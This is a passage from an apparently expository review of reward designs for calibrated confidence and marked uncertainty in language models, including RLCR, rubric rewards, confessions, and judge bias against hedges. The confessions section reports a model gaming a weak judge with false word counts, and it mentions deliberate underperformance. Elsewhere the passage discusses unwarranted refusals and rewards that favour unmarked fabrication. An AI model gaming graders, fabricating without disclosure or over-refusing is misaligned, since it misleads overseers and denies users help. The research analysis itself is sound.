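| 4B, correctness only | 58.2% | 0.049 | 0.167 |
| 4B, RLCR | 57.4% | 0.090 | **0.235** |
| 4B, RLEC | 57.4% | **0.013** | 0.214 |
| 30B, correctness only | 64.0% | 0.045 | 0.195 |
| 30B, RLCR | 64.2% | 0.025 | 0.236 |
| 30B, RLEC | 64.1% | **0.001** | **0.261** |

Neither method noticeably reduced the ability to answer. At 4B, RLCR has the higher score but a much larger shortfall than RLEC. The difference in shortfall is probably misleading, because He and colleagues count accuracy as zero if a model answers nothing at a given target. When that happens at the 0.9 target, it adds 0.9/10, or 0.090, to the shortfall. RLCR's shortfall is exactly 0.090 on four of the benchmarks, including GSM8K, where the model gets 93% of the problems right. This is probably because the model never stated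 a confidence of 0.9 or more on those benchmarks. That would make it too cautious at the top of the scale, whereas the shortfall is meant to measure overconfidence.

The average shortfall is also a poor test of whether a model follows the target, and the abstention curves are more informative. The model trained with b = 1 ignored the target, yet its average shortfall, with each benchmark counted equally, is 0.109, slightly better than RLEC's 0.114.

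At 30B, RLEC leads on both measures. Its higher score comes mainly from the three factual knowledge benchmarks. RLCR scores slightly higher on two of the three mathematics benchmarks and on both science benchmarks. When He and colleagues plotted the error rate against the share of questions answered, the two methods were similar overall. RLEC was slightly ahead when all questions were pooled, and RLCR was slightly ahead when the benchmarks counted equally. RLEC could be pushed to answer fewer questions than RLCR, which would be useful where errors are very harmful.

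RLCR also gave coarser control, because the model stated its confidence only in tenths even though the prompt allowed more decimal places. A cut-off of 0.91 would therefore reject every answer marked 0.9. If the RLCR model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained also used only tenths, that could help explain why it withheld so many correct answers at that cut-off.

### What RLCR learned

In the original experiments, Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight base model. The model reasoned about each question and answered it, then analyzed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. The researchers trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked some of the evidence.

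Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by their confidence. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier in the table is a separate language model that Damani and colleagues trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. The last column averages results on six datasets not used in training.

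| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy / calibration error / AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy / calibration error / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% / 0.53 / 0.54 | 53.3% / 0.40 / 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% / 0.37 / 0.50 | 53.9% / 0.46 / 0.50 |
| Correctness, with classifier | 63.0% / 0.07 / 0.66 | 53.9% / 0.24 / 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 0.03 / 0.69 | 56.2% / 0.21 / 0.68 |

The model trained only on correctness had a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, on HotpotQA and elsewhere, as it would if it stated 100% confidence nearly every time. RLCR largely corrected this while lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point.

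A model that is right 62% of the time could reach a calibration error of zero by always stating 62%, so RLCR's error of 0.03 doesn't by itself show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score also reflects this ability. Always stating 100% would give a Brier score of about 0.38, always stating 62% would give 0.24, and RLCR scored 0.21. Most of the improvement over always stating 100% therefore comes from lowering confidence overall, and a smaller part comes from telling right answers from wrong ones.

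On unfamiliar datasets, the stated confidence was still wrong by about 21 percentage points on average, which Damani and colleagues acknowledge is high. They also found that on datasets other than HotpotQA, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

Results on mathematics were mixed. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had almost the same accuracy as the correctness reward and a lower calibration error, 0.10 compared with 0.26. But the separate classifier also reached 0.10, and it distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

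Fine-tuning the model before RLCR on 500 examples, with uncertainty analyses written by the larger model DeepSeek-R1, also raised AUROC to 0.78. But it lowered accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the model forgot some of what it knew.

Prompting a model to analyze its uncertainty improves calibration only slightly without the calibration reward. When the researchers prompted the correctness-trained model to write such an analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09, but its replies were less than half as long. A developer who wants to save compute could reasonably leave the analysis out.

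### Ranking answers and getting the number right

After Explicit Risk Thresholding failed, Wu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model to state its confidence. One variant used the Brier-based reward, and another gave extra weight to users with thresholds near 0 and 1. They also tried using the PPO critic's prediction as the confidence, so the model didn't have to write a number. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

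| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Correctness only | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Brier-based reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | **0.902** |
| Extra weight on extreme thresholds | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 |
| PPO's critic | 38.7% | **0.061** | 0.881 |
| GPT-5, prompted for confidence | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The small model distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-5 did, although it solved far fewer problems. The comparison favours the small model because Wu and colleagues trained it to state its confidence on mathematics but only prompted GPT-5 to do so. It still shows that a model doesn't need to be large to learn this skill.

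The extra weight on extreme thresholds had roughly the effect the theory predicts. Averaged over all thresholds, it improved the ratio of correct to wrong answers more than the Brier-based reward did, but gave a lower AUROC.

Wu and colleagues then tested the models on SimpleQA, without any training on factual questions, and describe calibration as a skill that transfers even where a model lacks knowledge. Some ability to rank answers did transfer, since the Brier-trained model had an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.561 for the untrained one. But the trained model's stated confidence was poorly calibrated. The model was right only 5.8% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.459, which implies an average stated confidence of about 50%. Its Brier score was 0.341, worse than the 0.058 that a model with the same accuracy would have scored by always stating 0%.

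PPO's critic was even worse calibrated, with an error of 0.665, though it had been the best calibrated on BeyondAIME. Good calibration in the training subject was therefore a poor predictor of calibration elsewhere. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that trained confidence followed accuracy only near the training data.

A developer could correct the confidence numbers for a new subject by measuring how often answers marked 50% are right. That would help only if the developer had enough questions with known answers and could tell which subject a user's question belonged to.

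### A confidence for each step

Wu and colleagues also prompted the model to divide each mathematical solution into steps, state its confidence in each one, and briefly explain any doubt. They had labels only for the final answer, so they needed to combine the step confidences into one number to reward.

The experiments used two ways of combining the confidences for each step into one for the whole solution, multiplying them or taking the lowest. Suppose a wrong solution has ten steps, each given 80% confidence. The product is about 11%, which is suitably low for the whole solution even though the confidence in each step is too high. If the reward uses the minimum, the model has to give at least one step 11% to get the same result, so it has a reason to find the step most likely to fail.

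GPT-5 then judged whether each step was correct. The model trained on the minimum had an AUROC of 0.788 for individual steps, compared with 0.741 for the product and 0.617 before training. Its calibration error fell from 0.456 to 0.258. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower error of 0.130, but 89% of its steps were correct. It could therefore mark nearly every step as certain and still have a low error. The trained model got about 54% of its steps right, and its marks were more informative.

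This is the closest of these experiments to marking the lines of the aunt's letter, but the evidence is limited. GPT-5 could see the stated confidences and explanations while judging the steps, so they might have influenced its verdicts. More importantly, a letter has no final answer. The lowest confidence in a solution is a reasonable estimate for its final answer because one bad step usually makes that answer wrong. But an invented line about chapel could be wrong without affecting the line about the boat, so a trainer would need to check the lines separately.

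### Training the confidence without changing the answer

Bani-Harouni and colleagues rewarded only calibration, using the logarithmic score, capped to keep the penalty finite. Such a reward can encourage a model to give wrong answers deliberately. They avoided this by having the model generate its answer first, treating that answer as fixed, and applying the reward only to the model's stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10.

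Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, reduced calibration error from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before this training, the model mostly stated confidences of 8 or more. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, reached a slightly lower calibration error of 0.019 but also a lower AUROC of 0.817.

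Some other models also improved a lot but ended up less well calibrated. After the same training, calibration error fell from 0.533 to 0.148 for Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.362 to 0.130 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both reached an AUROC of about 0.9.

The TriviaQA-trained Llama model also had a lower calibration error on medical exam questions (0.115 instead of 0.448). On everyday reasoning questions, the error didn't improve (0.293 compared with 0.282 before training), but AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639. As with SimpleQA, the order of the confidences transferred better than their values.

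Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a model on QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, and had it rate its confidence in each answer separately. Only about a quarter of the answers were right. Calibration error fell from 0.532 to 0.082, but AUROC reached only 0.695. The model learned that its answers were usually wrong, but was less successful at learning which ones were right. The experiment scored each answer against known answers, and a trainer could score the claims in a longer reply the same way if reference answers were available.

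### Choosing between a target and a number

In theory, giving the model a confidence target in the prompt leads to the same decisions as applying a cut-off to the probability it states. He and colleagues found that the two methods had similar trade-offs in practice, so the choice between them depends mostly on who will use the answer.

A confidence target suits software that acts on answers automatically, because the model decides whether to answer and no one has to interpret a probability. The developer still needs to check accuracy at that target in the relevant subject. A user who asks for 90% and receives an answer can't tell that only 81% of the answers given at this setting are correct.

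The stated probability is usually more helpful to a person who can check an answer or use a good guess. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, a user who sets a target of 0.9 gets only "I am not sure", while RLCR provides the answer and a warning. The same RLCR reply can also serve several people with different thresholds. With RLEC, the user could ask again with a target of 0 to get the model's best guess, and would know to treat it with caution because the model had declined at 0.9.

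A stated probability is useful only if the user knows how to interpret it. A reply marked 50% meant something quite different on mathematics than on SimpleQA, and the user could not have told this from the reply. None of these experiments tested whether people made better decisions with the numbers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* also prefers ordinary phrases to percentages, so a developer following it would have to decide which probabilities should become "I think" and which need no mark. Models can't learn that choice from the rewards in these experiments, because they either stated a number with every answer or had no way to mark an answer as uncertain.

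## Experiments: rewards given by a language model judge

A reconstructed letter has no single correct text, so a grader can't compare it with a reference answer as it could a birthday. For such replies, trainers use an LLM judge, a second language model that checks the reply against a rubric of written criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of these rubrics, describes using them to add detail to rewards that otherwise check only the final answer, and to extend reinforcement learning to tasks with no checkable answer. A judge can also read a note about which line is a guess, so a trainer could reward marked approximations directly.

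### From written criteria to one number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical procedure. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each of which a judge can check on its own. It labels every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. During training, the judge decides whether a reply meets each one. If c_j is 1 when the reply meets criterion j and 0 when it doesn't, and w_j is that criterion's weight, the reward is

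r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j.

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so prompts with long rubrics don't count for more than prompts with short ones. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. They word the pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a reply earns points for avoiding the mistake.

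Another version of the experiment gave the judge the whole list of criteria with their labels and asked for one rating from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall, and the trainer doesn't have to choose weights. But the trainer can no longer tell how many points a reply earned for marking what it made up, which matters if the aim is to make replies with such marking score highest.

If the only criterion is "matches the reference answer", the formula becomes the ordinary correctness reward, which encourages guessing. A rubric discourages fabrication only if at least one criterion does so and has enough weight.

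### A rubric for the lost letter

The following rubric is an illustration with made-up weights. The judge sees the woman's request, her notes and the model's reply.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Drafts a letter | +2 |
| Includes everything in the notes and contradicts none of it | +3 |
| Shows correctly which sentences rest on the notes and which don't | +4 |
| Declines to draft anything | −1 |
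| Presents invented sentences as the aunt's words | −8 |
| Applies one general warning to the whole text | −3 |

Suppose the model's three possible drafts use the same 400 words and cover everything in the notes.

| Reply | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −1 | −1 |
| Letter with no marks | 2 + 3 − 8 | −3 |
| Letter with a blanket disclaimer | 2 + 3 − 3 | +2 |
| Letter with each sentence marked | 2 + 3 + 4 | **+9** |

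The deduction of 8 makes unmarked fabrication score lower than refusal. With a deduction below 6, fabrication would score higher, because the unmarked letter earns 5 points for drafting and fidelity and avoids the 1-point deduction for refusing. If a GRPO group contained only refusals and unmarked letters, training would then reinforce the unmarked letters.

The judge also has to detect the invention. If it does so with probability p, the unmarked letter earns 5 − 8p on average. The letter then earns less than a refusal only if p is above 75%, and less than a blanket disclaimer only if p is above 37.5%.

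If none of the sampled replies marks individual sentences, the blanket disclaimer scores highest and training will make it more common. A trainer would probably have to fine-tune the model first on some letters with individually marked sentences, as in Schulman's two-stage proposal.

#### Choosing criteria that separate the replies

*When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a prompt for writing rubrics for AI agents. Under this prompt, a criterion is useful only if a judge would answer it differently for failed and successful runs. For the letter, "Acknowledges that some details may be inaccurate" fails this test because the blanket disclaimer and the sentence-by-sentence marks both satisfy it. "Shows which sentences rest on the notes" passes because only the sentence-by-sentence marks satisfy it.

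*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) includes a similar prompt for coding agents. It allows deductions only for observable flaws, such as an unsupported claim, and not for the mere absence of something good. It also forbids listing the same behaviour as both a credit and a deduction. The letter rubric breaks that rule, since every reply either drafts a letter or declines to. Together, the two criteria are equivalent to a 3-point credit for drafting, with 1 point subtracted from every reply. GRPO removes the constant, so the deduction for refusing has the same effect as a larger credit for drafting.

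The credit for marks needs finer scoring, because few letters will have every mark right. Suppose a letter has 40 sentences and 5 of them rest on the notes. If the judge paid for the share of correct tags, a model that tagged every sentence "[invented]" would get 35 of the 40 right and collect 88% of the credit. A safer formula is

4 × (share of note-based sentences tagged as such + share of other sentences tagged as inferred or invented − 1),

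with a minimum of 0. Perfect tags still earn 4 points, but putting the same tag on everything earns nothing.

#### What standard weights would do

The weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* would rank the four replies differently. Suppose drafting and fidelity are essential, correct marks are important, and "avoids presenting invented sentences as the aunt's words" and "avoids a blanket disclaimer" are pitfalls. The total weight is then 4.5. The marked letter scores 1, the unmarked letter and the blanket disclaimer each score 0.64, and the refusal scores 0.40.

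The refusal scores 0.40 for avoiding two mistakes that a refusal can't make. It still scores well below the unmarked letter, because two essential criteria outweigh one pitfall. With these weights, training would favour fabrication over refusal until the model produced the marked reply.

### How well rubric rewards train a model

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. One of their experiments used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They held out 1,000 conversations for testing and trained on 3,500 of the others.

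| Training | Score on the held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | **35.9%** |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points to the plain rating, and the two together add 12. So much of the benefit comes from giving the judge something definite to check against. In the lost-letter example, the judge could check against the woman's notes. Gunjal and colleagues claim that even their weakest prompt-specific rubric significantly outperformed ratings with a reference, but the gap of 0.3 points is weak support for this claim.

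In their main experiments, they also tried using one fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", for every prompt. This list did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics, and they attribute the difference to the list leaving out what each prompt required and the mistakes each prompt was likely to produce. A general instruction to "be honest about uncertainty" could have the same weakness, because it doesn't specify which parts of a reply should be uncertain.

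GPT-4o mini judged the models in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the improvement may come from learning that judge's preferences. This can't explain all of it, because rubric training also beat plain ratings by up to 7% (relative) on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Neither result measures whether the model became better at marking its doubts, because a rubric can reward many other qualities.

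### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a model on conversations built around 15 traits. Two of these traits explicitly cover honesty about uncertainty and bear directly on fabrication. "Truthfulness" means keeping to the strongest claim the evidence supports, without playing down uncertainty to tell a cleaner story. "Metacognitive transparency" means making assumptions, uncertainty and self-corrections visible enough for a person to inspect.

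A language model wrote each conversation from a trait description and one of 12 domains, such as health, law or scientific research. The researchers steered it towards cases where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be enough. In a scientific analysis, for example, a truthful reply could need to separate measured results from assumed ones, much like tagging the lines of the aunt's letter. Each conversation came with criteria for what a good reply should do and which failures it should avoid.

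These conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of computing power on the standard mixture alone.

On new conversations of the same kind, the average score for seven of the traits rose from 0.406 to 0.607. Truthfulness rose from 0.371 to 0.542. Metacognitive transparency rose from 0.323 to 0.467 but was still the lowest of the seven after training.

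The model also did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations of deception, reward hacking, health advice and other behaviour. The average gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for running many tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

#### Was it the reward or the conversations?

The most useful control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. On ten representative evaluations, the model trained with this control reward did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The improvements therefore depended on the criteria used to score the replies, not just on exposure to conversations about uncertainty.

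Two further runs tested how well the training transferred to other subjects. A model trained without health or science conversations still improved on health evaluations. A model whose trait conversations were all about health beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. These results are encouraging for rubric-based honesty training, since stated confidence in the earlier experiments often transferred poorly to new subjects. But the two sets of experiments measured different things, and a model can learn to disclose its assumptions in every subject without learning how likely they are to be right.

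The gains were smaller on realistic prompts, averaging 3.6 points on the 16 of 53 evaluations that used real usage data from OpenAI's products. This suggests that part of the 9.1-point average depends on features of artificial tests, although the two groups of evaluations also differ in subject.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested how easily a prompt could undo the training. They told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, whose faults included making overconfident claims under uncertainty. The baseline's average score on five health and mental-health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell less, from 0.455 to about 0.336.

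#### More refusals in ordinary use

The trained model also refused more often. The table gives refusal rates and the average score on prompts that neither model refused.

| Evaluation | Refusals: baseline / trained | Score without refusals: baseline / trained |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 2.1% / 3.2% | 0.377 / 0.544 |
| Metacognitive transparency | 2.9% / 3.4% | 0.331 / 0.479 |
| Medical questions | 0.7% / 8.5% | 0.338 / 0.417 |
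| Everyday chat | 1.5% / 2.7% | not scored |

The scores improve even on prompts that both models answered, as they do in 19 of the 20 evaluations that Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this way. Refusals therefore don't explain the overall gains. But the comparison excludes refused prompts, so it can't establish whether the additional refusals were warranted. The trained model refused about one medical question in twelve, and an answer with its doubtful parts marked might have served some of the people asking better.

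The researchers rewarded all 15 traits together, including one for caution about possible harm, so the results don't show which one increased refusals or improved honesty. The paper gives no weights for the criteria and doesn't report how often the model marked a guess, invented something silently or declined. It is good evidence that a small amount of training on written criteria can change behaviour broadly, but only indirect evidence about the effect of rewarding marked approximations.

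### Multiplying two scores to replace flat refusals

A different OpenAI project dealt with unwarranted refusals on safety grounds. Its earlier models had learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, replaced this with a reward for the content of the reply. One judge scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, another scores its safety, s, from 0 to 1, and the reward is

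r = h × s.

A dangerous answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a safe but useless refusal gets very little. The model gets the most reward by helping as much as the safety policy allows. Before training with these rewards, the model learns three kinds of reply from fine-tuning examples: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives.

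Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in training approach. Human reviewers then compared their replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model's reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

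The new method also scored higher in automated grading of about 9,000 prompts, with the largest gain in helpfulness on malicious requests. Part of that gain came from the grading scale, which by definition gave a flat refusal the lowest mark and a refusal with safety information a higher one. The human result is more convincing because the reviewers used their own judgment.

The experiment concerned danger rather than uncertainty, but a trainer could use the same formula with an honesty score in place of s. Suppose the refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, the unmarked letter scores 0.9 and 0.1, and the marked letter scores 0.8 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.10, 0.09 and 0.80, so both bad replies get almost no reward. Averaging them gives 0.55, 0.50 and 0.90, so the refusal gets a fairly high reward for its honesty even though it barely helps.

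The formula has two weak points here. If the judge misses the fabrication and gives the unmarked letter full marks for honesty, that letter earns 0.9, more than the marked one. Yuan and colleagues also count a clear, well-reasoned refusal as a form of help. That makes sense when the request is dangerous, but for the aunt's letter it would raise the reward for an articulate, unwarranted refusal.

### Rewarding admissions in a separate report

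OpenAI's "confessions" method rewards honesty separately from the main reply. The model answers as usual, then writes a second text about how well it did. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the judge rewards this confession only for honesty. Admitting a failure doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so the model has no incentive to hide it.

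In the confession, the model lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether its answer achieved each item, and then describes any uncertainties and judgement calls. For the aunt's letter, it could report that the user asked for the original text and that the line about chapel had no basis in the notes.

The method can work with an imperfect judge. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, so the trick has the higher expected reward. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and check. If the judge accepts the admission more than half the time, admitting the trick has a higher expected reward than denying it.

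To test this argument, Barak and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge that was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter from a chef with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words, then reported in its confession that the counts were wrong. During training, the judge became worse at detecting such failures in the main answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. A model rewarded for sentence-level marks can likewise learn to produce marks that only look right to the judge.

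A later analysis used several unfamiliar evaluations to compare the model's confessions before and after training. When the model had behaved badly, it was more likely after training to name a specific requirement it had failed. Results seemed to get worse on one evaluation, which was about deliberate underperformance. Most of the apparent declines there were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason.

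Confessions are less suited to sincere mistakes. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they had broken an instruction through confusion than when they had done so intentionally. A model that gives a wrong birthday by mistake may have nothing to confess. Invented sentences in a letter should be easier to confess, since the model can compare the letter with the notes in the prompt.

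The main answer is also still rewarded as before. If its judge scores a clean letter above one full of tags, the model earns the most reward by writing the clean letter and admitting the inventions afterwards. The woman benefits only if somebody shows her the confession. One practical advantage for trainers is that the confession judge needs no correct answers to compare with, so OpenAI could add confessions to all its reinforcement learning tasks, including those where nobody knows which claims are true.

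### When the rubric prefers assertive replies

Criteria written for other purposes can discourage a model from marking its fabrications. Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 describes a self-critique rubric that the model uses to judge its own replies. The developers note that this rubric may favour replies that sound assertive.

The five-outcome rewards from the theory section show how much such a preference could matter. In the worked example, the model should drop its mark when its chance of being right, q, is above 0.86. Now suppose the judge adds a bonus of b to every unmarked answer, right or wrong, because it sounds better. Dropping the mark then pays when

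0.3q + b > 1.8(1 − q), or q > (1.8 − b)/2.1.

With a bonus of 0.5, the cut-off falls to 0.62. The model should then state an answer without hedging when it has a 65% chance of being right, although the trainer chose the other rewards so that it would hedge. A criterion for clarity or confidence could add such a bonus unintentionally, so a trainer has to check the whole rubric, not just the lines about honesty.

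### Marking long answers claim by claim

Most of these rewards give one score to a whole reply. The earlier experiments that scored single steps or answers relied on known correct answers, which are often unavailable for a long reply.

A rubric written in advance can require the letter to mention the leaking roof, which is in the notes. But nobody knows what the model will invent until it replies, so the rubric can't include a criterion for the chapel. The judge must therefore split the finished text into claims, decide what each claim is based on, and compare that with the model's marks.

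Even a fairly accurate judge can make this reward unreliable. In the letter with 40 sentences, 5 rest on the notes. Suppose the model tags all 40 correctly. If the judge misclassifies each sentence 10% of the time, it will on average identify 4.5 of the note-based sentences and wrongly add 3.5 of the others. Of the 8 sentences the judge attributes to the notes, the model has tagged only 4.5 that way, or 56%. Of the 32 it does not attribute to the notes, the model's tags agree on 31.5, or 98%. Under the earlier formula, perfect tagging earns about 2.2 of the 4 points.

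The loss is so large because few sentences are based on the notes, and the judge's false matches outnumber them even though it misjudges only a small share of the other sentences. A trainer could reduce the loss by making the judge quote the words in the notes that support each match, and by rejecting any match without a supporting quotation. This works only for material in the prompt. A search engine could help the judge check whether other claims are true, but not where the model got them.

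### What would count as a direct test

None of the experiments described here isolates a reward that scores a marked attempt above both refusal and unmarked fabrication. Liang and colleagues rewarded abstaining and explaining what was missing. Safe-completion training rewards partial answers, but for safety reasons. Confession training rewards admissions made in a separate text, and the beneficial-trait reward combines honesty with many other aims. RLCR comes closest for short questions, but it doesn't reward marking individual claims or their origin.

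The control that Jagadeesh and colleagues used would suit a direct test. A trainer could train three copies of a model on the same partly answerable requests. The reward would be for general helpfulness in the first copy, for helpfulness with a deduction for fabrication in the second, and for the full rubric, with credit for correct marks, in the third. If only the third copy produced more marked attempts without more refusals, the credit for marks would be the likely cause. People who knew which passages were invented would need to check a sample of the replies, because the same judge's scores could rise even if the marks were wrong.

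## Tests of the graders: do judges and reward models punish expressed doubt?

The rewards in the earlier sections work only if the grader applies them correctly. If a judge marks "I think it was 14 March" wrong when the date is right, the model loses points for admitting doubt, whatever the trainer intended. Researchers can check for this without training anything, by adding a hedge to a finished reply without changing the facts and seeing whether the score changes. Most of the graders in these tests gave the hedged version a lower score, though the drop varied a lot.

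### The same answer with and without a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether expressed doubt or certainty changes a judge's verdict. Its question-answering part contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer once with a phrase of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and once with a phrase of certainty, such as "very confidently". People then corrected the wording. Five LLM judges saw the question, a reference answer and one version of the reply. They had to decide only whether the reply was correct, so a hedge should have made no difference.

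The table covers GPT-4's answers, of which 844 were right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right answers passed: plain / hedged | Wrong answers passed: plain / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% / 88.5% | 8.3% / 11.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% / 77.4% | 14.7% / 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% / 73.7% | 17.9% / 11.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% / 91.8% | 32.1% / 23.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% / 47.8% | 53.2% / 12.8% |

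Adding a hedge to correct answers raised the share that GPT-4o marked wrong from 7% to 26%, and Llama-3-8B marked more than half of the hedged ones wrong. GPT-4-turbo was slightly more lenient towards hedged answers. The paper concludes that more capable judges are less easily swayed. This holds for the two Llama models, but GPT-4o did much worse here than GPT-4-turbo. The effect also varies with the answers being judged. On the Bing chatbot's correct answers, hedging lowered GPT-4o's pass rate by 6.6 points instead of 19.

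Four of the five judges also failed more of the wrong answers when those answers were hedged. Llama-3-8B's pass rate fell by 47 points on right answers and 40 on wrong ones, so hedging mostly made it stricter overall rather than better at catching errors. OpenAI's ranking places a hedged wrong answer above an unhedged wrong one, but a judge like this is more likely to give full marks to the unhedged one.

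A judge might reasonably read some of the hedges as abstentions. One of EMBER's examples begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives an answer. But nine human annotators, three for each version, graded 100 of the answers and matched the benchmark's labels about equally often, 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The sample is too small to rule out a slight bias, but a 19-point drop would probably have shown up.

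### A hedged right answer against a flat wrong one

EMBER also has 823 pairs of replies to an instruction, one right and one wrong, from which the judge must pick the right one. GPT-4o picked correctly 93.3% of the time when neither reply contained a hedge, and 88.3% when only the right reply did. The same change lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy from 88.5% to 72.0% and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0% to 46.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

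Hedging affects the judge's choice more when the replies are closer in quality. In a further test, Llama-3-70B compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo without any guarantee that exactly one was right. It chose GPT-4o's reply 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to that reply. Changing the judge's prompt reduced the bias in some cases but did not remove it.

All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures may not apply to the judges trainers use now. Newer evidence comes from reward models, which output a score directly and don't need a written rubric.

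### Reward models and confident wording

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made two copies of each reply and appended a random confidence score, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when the dataset had marked the reply as the worse of two and low confidence would have been more appropriate.

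In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the problem persists in newer reward models, including the one that led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time. They tested five models on about 27,300 questions from four datasets, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X." Their ideal ranking matches OpenAI's, except that it omits abstention.

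The first column of results shows how much less often the model scored the right answer above a wrong one when only the right answer was hedged. The last column shows how often the model preferred a hedged wrong answer to the same answer stated without a hedge (ideally, always). The figures after the arrows show the results after the correction described below.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | Hedged wrong answer preferred to flat one, on the MMLU exam questions |
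|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 9.4 → −3.6 | 37.6% → 48.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 2.9% → 82.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 6.1% → 69.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 28.3% → 80.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 2.4% → 47.1% |

The average loss before the correction was 22.6 points. On MMLU questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked a wrong answer highest, it still scored the unhedged version of the right answer above the hedged version 98.6% of the time. On questions it ranked correctly, the figure was 99.7%, so the preference barely depended on whether the model could identify the right answer.

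The correction removes the component of the reward model's internal activations that represents hedging, and the model then computes its score. The researchers find this component's direction by taking the difference between the average activations for hedged answers and for flat ones. After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the flat right answer 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the question correctly and 33.7% when it hadn't, which is much closer to what a trainer would want. Its average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

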